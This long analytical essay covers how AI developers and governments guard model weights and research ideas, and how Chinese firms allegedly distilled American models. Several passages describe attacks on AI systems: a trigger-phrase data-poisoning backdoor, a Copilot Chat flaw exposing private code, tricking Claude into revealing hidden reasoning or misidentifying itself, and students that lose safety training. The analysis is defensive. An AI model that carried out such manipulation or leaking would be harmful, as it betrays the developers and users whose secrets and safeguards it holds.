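The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends technical standards for high-security AI data centres and cooperation with developers to protect their work from hackers and insiders. It assigns much of the work to CAISI, the small government centre that compares American and Chinese models. The Washington think tank IFP points out that the plan lists what agencies "should" do but is not binding.

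CAISI also has a small budget, about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan from a government technology fund. The whole budget would pay for less than seven hours of Anthropic's short-term computing. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the plan asks of it on preparing for advanced AI, and $26 million for a minimal version. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, but even its higher figure is about a tenth of the $850 million the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of its government budget to such work as Britain does.

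The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's minimal version, and most of it would go on testing models. IFP expects that a centre of this size could hold meetings with industry and contribute to international standards, but would lack the capacity to protect American AI secrets proactively. It could also do little to set up the information-sharing centre that the plan calls for, where banks, utilities and other operators would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could prepare.

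Work on standards is further along. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July, speakers presented RAND's standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's standard, and CAISI's framework for data centre security. The Task Force also showed a version of the government's rules for secret intelligence rooms, adapted for AI companies. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, so the intelligence agencies are paying some attention. Auditors can check companies against a standard and governments can require companies to meet it, but a standard alone is not binding.

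Congress has used military purchasing to push AI companies towards better security. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and include it in its contracts. The framework doesn't bind companies that don't sell to the armed forces. Even a supplier might protect the version it sells to the Pentagon and guard the same weights less well elsewhere, unless the contract covers every copy.

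The government's most forceful intervention so far restricted who could use a model. In June 2026, according to Zhou's account of Anthropic's filing, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Export law can also require a company to get permission before showing certain technology or source code to employees of some nationalities, even inside the United States. This gives the government some control over who works near the secrets. Anthropic admits that its compliance has not always been effective and that outsiders have bypassed its controls.

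An executive order in the same month took a softer approach. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Early access helps officials learn what a model can do, and so how much protection it deserves, but it comes too late to protect the model during the months when the company is training it and using it internally.

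China's approach to its own secrets is harder to see from outside. The government has not stopped companies from giving away the weights of leading models, which suggests it values the influence and customers this brings more than it fears copying. It seems more protective of people. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

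### Should the public pay, or the law compel?

The Cipher Brief argues that AI companies can't deal with hostile states alone, because they lack a government's tools and legal powers. It recommends that intelligence agencies find out which companies foreign spies are targeting and tell them quickly, in classified briefings if necessary. It also recommends designating AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, like the electricity grid, with one federal agency responsible for helping the sector defend itself. These measures would be cheap compared with building secure data centres. Companies can't buy a warning that a particular supplier has an infiltrator, and such a warning may be worth more to them than another hundred guards.

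Large subsidies are harder to justify. A company that can sign contracts for $895 billion can surely pay for its own security, and its owners will keep most of the profit from the secrets it protects. Public money might also replace private money instead of adding to it. If a company would have spent $500 million on security anyway and the government gives it $500 million, it may spend its own money on chips instead. The usual answer is for the government to fund work that no single company would pay for, such as standards, research on secure chips and counterintelligence, and to leave companies to protect their own buildings. The government could also pay only for spending above a required minimum, so that the company has to spend its own share first.

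Compulsory security rules avoid the subsidy and prevent domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by spending less. But they don't bind foreign companies. Zhou notes that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and expand faster. That warning is about AI regulation in general, and it applies less to security rules than to most others, such as limits on what a model may tell customers, because a security rule can stop a foreign competitor from stealing the model. A security rule still does harm if it delays the company by more months than stealing the model would have saved the competitor.

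Rules also tend to favor established companies. A firm with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can easily hire a hundred security staff, but for a start-up they might cost more than its whole research team. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. Setting the threshold by a model's capability would do this reasonably well, because it would exempt small companies whose models are years behind and not worth stealing, while still covering those whose models are nearly as good as the best.

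Sceptics can also point to the government's own record. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, love affairs and foreign friends, which a spy could use for blackmail. The SL5 draft would have AI companies collect similar forms from their staff, so a badly run vetting scheme could let a foreign intelligence service identify the most vulnerable employees at every leading laboratory. If a government held all the companies' forms in one place, they would be an even more valuable target.

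A law could still set a modest requirement that every frontier developer reach SL3. If Ladish is right that companies have good commercial reasons to do so anyway, the law would cost most of them little and would mainly affect those relying on other companies' caution. Auditors could test companies against RAND's new standard. SL4 and SL5 are much harder to require because nobody can yet show that a company has reached them, and a company could spend billions of dollars satisfying inspectors without becoming any better at stopping spies.

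## Can research ideas be kept secret?

A company can keep its model weights in a guarded building and limit how much data leaves, but neither measure stops researchers from sharing ideas they remember. Somebody who understands a new training technique can explain it in a few sentences. Before the company can use the technique, many people have to understand it, including those who write the code, prepare the data and run the training, and they still know it after they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose 2026 RAND study was the first systematic attempt to work out how to protect such ideas, point out that former employees may not even realise which parts of their knowledge are secret. If ideas leak this easily, a company might do better to spend its money on developing new ones than on protecting those it has.

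### Researchers who change companies

AI researchers change employers often, and many go straight to a competitor. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, 13 have left. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI.

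Suppose that 100 people at a company know a technique, that 10% of staff leave each year, and that 60% of the leavers join rivals, as they did at DeepMind. Each person then has a 6% chance per year of joining a rival. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so within six months is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. If only ten people know the technique, the chance is 27%. The 10% is an assumption, but probably not too high. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%.

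A confidentiality agreement may stop researchers who join a rival from handing over documents, but they can hardly avoid using what they have learned. For example, a researcher who has watched an experiment fail won't suggest that the new employer try it. Information can also leak before anyone changes jobs. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

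Even a company that keeps its staff has to decide how far to trust new hires. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, so departing staff took relatively few of its ideas with them. But Zeki found that its research and engineering workforce had been growing by about 152% a year. At that rate, at least 60% of those working there at the end of a year joined during that year.

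Secrecy may drive researchers away. In 2025, DeepMind introduced stricter reviews of research papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind lost staff around the time these rules came in, and that the rules made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the departures, since current and former employees also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

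### Researchers who change countries

When a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, the ideas stay in the United States, although a spy could now get them from either company. Moves to China are much rarer. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at a leading AI conference that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, three were elsewhere, and ten had gone to Chinese institutions, an average of fewer than two a year.

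But a few people can make a large difference. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu more recently left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Neither account accuses them of taking secrets. They were entitled to take their skill and judgement with them, and these may be worth more to a new employer than any particular trick.

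The people in the sample were already prominent in 2019, and most probably worked at universities, so they may not represent the staff of a frontier company today. The flow may also be increasing. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that growing numbers of Chinese researchers in all fields are returning home.

### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

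RAND's study began with a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by sending in answers, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The researchers asked which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work, then compared the two sets of answers to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or needlessly strong. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, while four were security engineers and three specialised in human espionage. The study is therefore better evidence about how spies might get at ideas than about how protection would affect research.

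Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that determine how hard an insight is to guard:

- **Size and complexity.** One person can memorise a short formula, but not a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** An idea that every engineer needs for daily work has more possible leakers than one that a small team can keep to itself.
- **Location.** An idea that exists in several places, as a training recipe does, needs different protection in each.
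- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from how a finished model behaves.

They find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This is a judgement from examples, since nobody has measured either quantity across many insights. But it suggests that a company can't simply lock away its few most valuable ideas, because some of them, such as the transformer's attention mechanism, are among the easiest to pass on.

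The study lists 44 methods of attack, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are specific to ideas. Attackers can learn from former employees, read a screen over somebody's shoulder, watch or listen from outside a building, or plant cameras or microphones inside it. They might also contaminate training data so that a model later leaks secrets in response to a particular phrase or date. The sixth method is elicitation, in which a spy draws information out of somebody through apparently innocent conversation. For example, a spy at a conference dinner might say something slightly wrong about a training method and wait for a researcher to correct it.

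Several of these methods would be nearly useless for stealing a file of a terabyte or more. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. Such a device could never have transmitted a modern model's weights, but it could have picked up many research meetings. In 2014, researchers at MIT showed that they could recover speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet, which vibrates slightly when someone talks nearby.

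The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversations and conference talks. They also thought even amateurs (OC1) could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and staff who can be tricked. These attacks depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill, so a company can make many of them harder at little cost.

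AI tools are a newer risk. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code from victims' private files.

### What each level of protection adds

Each of RAND's insight security levels (ISLs) assumes that the company has also protected its model weights suitably. The most important measure from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the knowledge their job requires.

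| Level | Main additions | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet; software that watches for intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; formal procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements; monitoring of transfers between them | Screening of new staff, spot checks, no personal devices for research |
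| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; networks cut off from the internet; soundproof rooms | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Separate suppliers for different compartments; rooms built to the standard for secret intelligence | No remote work, tighter travel limits, government clearance or similar vetting, possibly living on site |

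Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional Dr Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how another team's secret recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends her a summary instead. At ISL3, the summary goes through a channel that records the transfer and alerts security staff because the two teams have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden mark so the company can trace a leak. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people in that team's secure building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a disk to a handover point.

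Dr Chen gets an answer every time, but at the higher levels she waits longer and can't easily ask a follow-up question. She also never sees the parts of the recipe that might have given her an idea of her own. The experts disagreed about whether this kind of protection justifies the lost productivity. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

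ISL5's vetting could also exclude many of the people who produce the ideas. RAND's version limits the most sensitive insights to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared Americans. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that he found it hard to imagine the country losing as much to theft as these researchers contribute. Nobody has measured the theft, so his comparison is an informed opinion, but a company that excluded these researchers would certainly lose a great deal.

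China has already introduced travel limits of the kind found at ISL4 and ISL5. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that China had restricted academics and managers of state companies for years, but had not previously reached this far into private companies. Nusca thinks the rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep good researchers. An American company that imposed similar limits by itself would probably lose people faster, since they could join a competitor in the same city.

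### One spy in a hundred

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, of how an AI race between the United States and China might develop. In a supplement to it, Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, tried to put numbers on the security of ideas. Dean counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of preventing the theft of one kilobyte out of its ten most important kilobytes from the past month. A kilobyte is roughly 170 words. The weights in the forecast take up two terabytes, which is two billion times as much. (Dean gives the ratio as about a million, which doesn't fit these figures.)

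Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company had fairly broad access to its ideas, and expected about 2,000 through 2026. In the scenario, AI then takes over much of the research and the company restricts access to 200 people and later to 100. Dean assumed that 0.5% of those with access were leaking to China at first, rising to 1% in 2026. The 0.5% figure roughly matches the share of spies among the most important staff of the wartime atomic bomb project.

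If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People with access | Share compromised | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 5% |

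If one employee in a hundred is compromised, a company can meet Dean's 95% standard only by telling each secret to about five people. To share it with 100 people, the company would have to reduce the proportion of compromised employees to about one in 2,000. In Dean's scenario, the last American leaker loses access when the group shrinks from 200 to 100, and the company becomes secure against the strongest attackers in 2028. Shrinking the group wouldn't be enough without much better screening, and Dean does assume extreme isolation and surveillance by superhuman AI.

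The 1% rate behind these percentages is a guess, and intelligence services don't choose their targets at random. They would try hardest to recruit the people who know most, so a small, well-informed group would be more dangerous than the formula suggests. But a company can watch 100 people much more closely than 2,000.

Compartments would help mainly by reducing how much each spy can take. Suppose a company divides its 200 people into four compartments of 50, each holding a quarter of a secret recipe. The chance that at least one of the 200 is compromised is still 87%, but the chance that a particular compartment contains a spy is about 39%, and the chance that all four do is about 2%. This protects a recipe that is useless in parts better than it protects a collection of separate tricks, because a thief can use whichever tricks he gets.

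Dean's forecast has so far been closer on the number of people with access and on China's lag than on China's response. The ten companies in Zeki's data have an average of about 2,090 researchers and advanced engineers each, close to the 2,000 people Dean expected to have access, though the companies vary greatly in size and not everybody in these jobs sees the best ideas. Dean expected China to remain about six months behind, and CAISI's estimates for spring and summer 2026 were six to eight months. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026 and to do little to protect ideas before 2027. But Moonshot was still releasing its own models in July, and the travel limits were in place by May.

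The scenario's timetable also looked too fast at first. AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. METR has found that progress at Anthropic has since roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that actual progress may have caught up somewhat. There is no public evidence on the most important number, the share of employees who are compromised, though Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing trade secrets from Google shows that it isn't always zero.

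### Guarding the weights and letting ideas go

Brundage proposes protecting the weights of the most capable models very well and accepting that many ideas will leak. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can easily remember them and pass them on. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even for research, so a company can restrict access to them and still let people use the model. Ideas are also worth nothing until somebody runs them on computing hardware, which governments can control to some extent. He would still protect some ideas "for at least some period of time".

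This fits RAND's framework quite well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights. Protecting the weights also protects any methods a thief could work out from them.

But they also argue that some insights are worth more than any single model, because a rival can reuse them in every model it builds. If this is right, Brundage would have companies give their strongest protection to the model, which is the less valuable asset.

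The objection is weaker against a rival that is short of chips. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, was trained with an estimated thirtieth of the computing used for Grok 4. If better methods triple the value of each chip every year, a company with a thirtieth of the leader's computing would need methods about three years ahead of the leader's to build an equally good model. Stealing all the leader's ideas would only make its methods equal. If its methods had been a year behind, the theft would triple what it got from each chip, which is a large gain but not enough to catch up. Stolen weights would give it the leader's model immediately. Brundage's position is therefore strongest while export controls keep China short of chips, and would become harder to defend if China could train models as large as America's.

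Where a company should spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the chance of losing a secret. Suppose a company's ideas are worth $20 billion to it and its weights $10 billion, and it can afford only one security programme. A programme that reduced the chance of a serious leak of the ideas from 95% to 85% would save an expected $2 billion. One that reduced the chance of theft of the weights from 50% to 20% would save an expected $3 billion, even though the weights are worth half as much. These numbers are invented, but security spending could plausibly reduce the risk to weights more than the risk to ideas when 1,000 people know the ideas and almost nobody needs direct access to the weights.

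The same reasoning supports spending something to protect ideas. The steps up to ISL2 are cheap, and RAND considers ISL3 achievable for a fairly ordinary company, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. Asking researchers to live on site is much harder to justify when some of their former colleagues have already taken the same ideas to a competitor.

### Keeping an idea for a few months

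A company may not need to keep an idea secret forever. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which urged American laboratories to lock down their secrets. It marks as wrong his prediction that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead, because Chinese open-weight models were only three to six months behind. The scorecard's author told a reader that "the lockdown buys time, not denial" in these circumstances.

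In a close race, secrecy may be worth paying for even if it only delays a rival. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally good model to a third each year, and a rival gets all of the leader's ideas after a fixed delay. With a delay of two months, the rival needs about 20% more computing than the leader to match its model. With six months it needs 73% more, and with a year three times as much. For a training run that costs the leader $1 billion, lengthening the delay from two months to six would raise the rival's cost from about $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

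DeepMind's six-month embargo is meant to gain this kind of delay without ending publication. It can't stop a researcher from leaving in the second month, so a company also has to limit how many people know the idea. By the earlier estimate, telling ten people instead of 100 reduces the chance of losing one of them to a rival within six months from 95% to 27%. ISL2 already calls for such limits, which don't require a new building.

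Keeping an idea secret gives no further advantage once rivals have found it themselves. The value of a delay also depends on the pace of research. If AI doubled that pace, a rival kept six months behind would need 3 times the leader's computing power instead of 1.73 times, though it would probably also discover more of the ideas itself in that time.

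## Does copying from a model's answers make theft unnecessary?

A company can guard its model weights and keep its methods secret, but it still has to give customers the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it takes only accounts and money. American intelligence agencies and AI companies say that Chinese developers did it on an enormous scale in 2025 and 2026. If distillation gives a rival most of what the weights would, a company gains little by spending billions of dollars to guard the weights.

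### How distillation works

The model that gives the answers is the "teacher", and the one that trains on them is the "student". A developer starts with a student that can already write and program reasonably well, usually one it has pre-trained at its own expense. It sends the teacher many questions about whatever the student should get better at, collects the answers, and throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the teacher's programs to see whether they work. The student then trains on the rest, one token at a time. For each token, the training algorithm calculates an error:

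Error = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher produced. If the student gave it 10%, the error is 2.3, and if training raises that to 60%, the error falls to 0.5. After training on many thousands of answers, the student tends to answer new questions as the teacher would.

A company that distils its own model has an advantage over outsiders, who usually have only the model's text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the company can also use the teacher model's internal probabilities, which show how close the alternatives to each token came. Outsiders try hard to obtain text that includes the teacher's reasoning, which is much more useful than a bare answer because the student can imitate every step.

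The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries a task and receives a reward for doing well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Other developers use a teacher to write tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

Better protection for the weights doesn't stop a rival from copying a model through its answers, because the provider sells those answers to customers. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for testing defences, starts from the problem that a provider can't distinguish a single distillation query from a legitimate one. A request to find the fault in a program could come from a programmer or from a rival collecting a million examples to train its own model.

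### What a student can learn

The Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming, the use of software tools and the interpretation of images among the main targets. How much a student acquires depends partly on how many answers the developer collects and how much computing it has for training. One way to measure the result is:

Share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

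A student that improves from 40 to 70 when its teacher scores 80 has closed 75% of the gap.

On a narrow task, copying can capture a very high share of a model's ability. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five proprietary models to predict which parts of a document readers would pay attention to, then trained smaller "student" models on their combined scores for 10,000 documents. A student with 8 billion weights kept 90% of the combination's advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best of the five teachers. A student with 150 million weights kept only 63%. Tripling the number of documents hardly improved a simpler model, so the choice of student mattered more than the amount of data. Each provider would also find 10,000 requests very hard to notice.

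Results for reasoning are more mixed. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that student models improved after distillation in most of the combinations tested. On some logic puzzles, though, they gained little, and in a few cases they got worse. Small students sometimes have trouble learning from a far more capable teacher, but the benefit of a much stronger teacher usually outweighed this difficulty.

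Some of a model's qualities transfer badly through its answers. *aiXamine* (2026) measured how well models withstand inputs designed to make them misbehave, and found that training a model on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 cut that model's score from 56.9 to 2.6. Anthropic and the Forum both warn that students are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. A developer collecting good answers has no use for refusals, and so has good reason to discard them. A student also doesn't receive the teacher's training recipe, although the student's developer may be able to guess parts of it.

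### What the American agencies allege

The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026 from three American agencies: the NSA (which intercepts foreign communications), CISA (the government's cyber defence agency) and the FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It calls distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication.

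The advisory alleges that the companies sent requests through cloud providers, services that resell many companies' models, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the answers for signs of deliberate tampering. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

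The agencies also list the American models that the companies targeted, but this evidence is less clear. The advisory names 12 models from which DeepSeek took data to train R1 and V3, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. But R1 came out in January 2025, six months before Grok 4 and seven before GPT-5. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean the updates, but answers from GPT-5 cannot explain the results that made R1 famous. Moonshot's list includes one model, GPT-oss-20b, that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

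The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Including the purchase price of that data would make little difference, since ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000 at $15 per million, a common price for a leading model in 2025. The more important omission is what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

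### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most figures on this kind of copying. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June letter to US senators about a further campaign. Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives Anthropic's much larger figure for Alibaba.

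| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Period, if given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | April to June |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | May to July |

The September report counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to a Ukrainian summary, *Anthropic details cyber-espionage campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek* (Syzov, 2026). The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so either its traffic rose very quickly in the summer or Anthropic had missed much of it in June.

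Anthropic's evidence about who was responsible is fairly specific. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour. But outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with these companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic also used the February disclosure to argue for American export controls on chips.

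In a February memo to members of the House of Representatives, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' capabilities, according to a post by dearhueman that cites CNN. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic disclosed that month, so if distillation was central to DeepSeek's work, most of the answers it used must have come from other companies' models.

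### The replies

The day after the advisory appeared, China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations reflect anxiety about losing technological dominance.

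Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading companies routinely distil their own models. But this doesn't rebut the allegation that the companies used fake accounts to distil somebody else's. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that neither the ministry nor, as far as is publicly known, the companies have rebutted the specific allegations. The companies' silence isn't an admission, but six companies with a good answer would have had an obvious reason to give it. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but how much it achieved is much less certain.

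### How much of China's progress does it explain?

If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have yielded about 300 billion tokens. That would be at most about 3% of what leading developers use for pre-training, which is more than ten trillion tokens. It would be a very large amount for post-training, however, where developers use far fewer examples to teach skills such as programming. Distillation on this scale could substantially change what a model is good at, but Alibaba would still have to build a strong model first.

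Copying would also be cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $4.5 million, and shared subscriptions could have lowered that further. Anthropic's chips generated the answers, so Alibaba didn't have to use its own, which is valuable to a country short of chips. But Anthropic points out that a distiller still needs advanced chips to use the answers on a large scale.

The share of the gap that a student closes can overstate distillation's contribution, because the developer might have improved the student in some other way. In the earlier example, distillation raised the score from 40 to 70. If reinforcement learning on the same budget would have raised it to 65, the teacher's answers added five points beyond what the developer could have achieved without them.

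*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made this comparison with small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning more than distillation did. The best 32-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning also beat its distilled counterpart, though another did poorly, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. This is good evidence that distillation isn't the only way to catch up in mathematics. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and the models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Distillation may help more with messy work that computers can't easily grade.

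In November, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot evidently thinks the models' answers are worth some trouble. The same article says that Z.AI's next flagship model is running late. One late model could have many causes, but if companies that lose access to the best models consistently fall further behind, the agencies' view will look stronger.

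Kimi K3's uneven abilities are also consistent with distillation having played a large role in some areas. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. K3 was better than the leading American models at building websites but far worse at attacking browsers. A distiller can easily collect examples of good websites, but public versions of American models usually refuse to write attacks. The gap could also exist because Moonshot worked harder on websites.

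The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a more comforting conclusion on the day of the advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." This would be true of a student model that only imitated one teacher. But a student can learn from several teachers with different strengths, as in the experiment on readers' attention, and then improve further through reinforcement learning. Distillation probably explains much of how quickly Chinese companies match new skills in American models, but less of the quality of the models they start from. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

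### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so distillers there have to disguise themselves. Fraudulent accounts most often came in through Anthropic's programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, so it has tightened identity checks on those groups, and honest applicants now have more to prove. Banning one account achieves little if the distiller has thousands. Anthropic found one network of intermediaries running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with ordinary customers' requests mixed in.

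Limits on use have the same weakness. Alibaba's alleged traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. Even if Anthropic limited each account to 100 exchanges a day, which would anger many programmers, a distiller could match that traffic with about 16,400 accounts.

Monitoring works better when providers look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic. Some honest customers also behave this way, and because honest customers vastly outnumber distillers, even a good detector will flag many of them. If a provider has 10 million accounts and 25,000 belong to distillers, a detector that catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 23,750 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones.

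Companies can also hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary, according to Syzov, but distillers found ways to make Claude reveal more. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI system that let them move hidden reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see where an answer went wrong.

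A more aggressive approach is to make the answers less useful for training. The agencies suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a way of changing the model's style so that, for example, it follows dead ends or adds distractions. It measures how much accuracy both the model and the students trained on its answers lose on mathematics problems, since a defence that ruins the answers for everyone would be pointless. In the example above, four out of five altered replies would go to honest customers if all flagged users sent the same number of requests, and those customers would not know why the service had become worse.

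Distillers can adapt to such changes. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* finds that further training can undo much of the protection. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says research on these defences is at an early stage. It also covers watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the text that can later show that somebody trained on it. A watermark may help prove a case, but it doesn't remove what the student model has learned.

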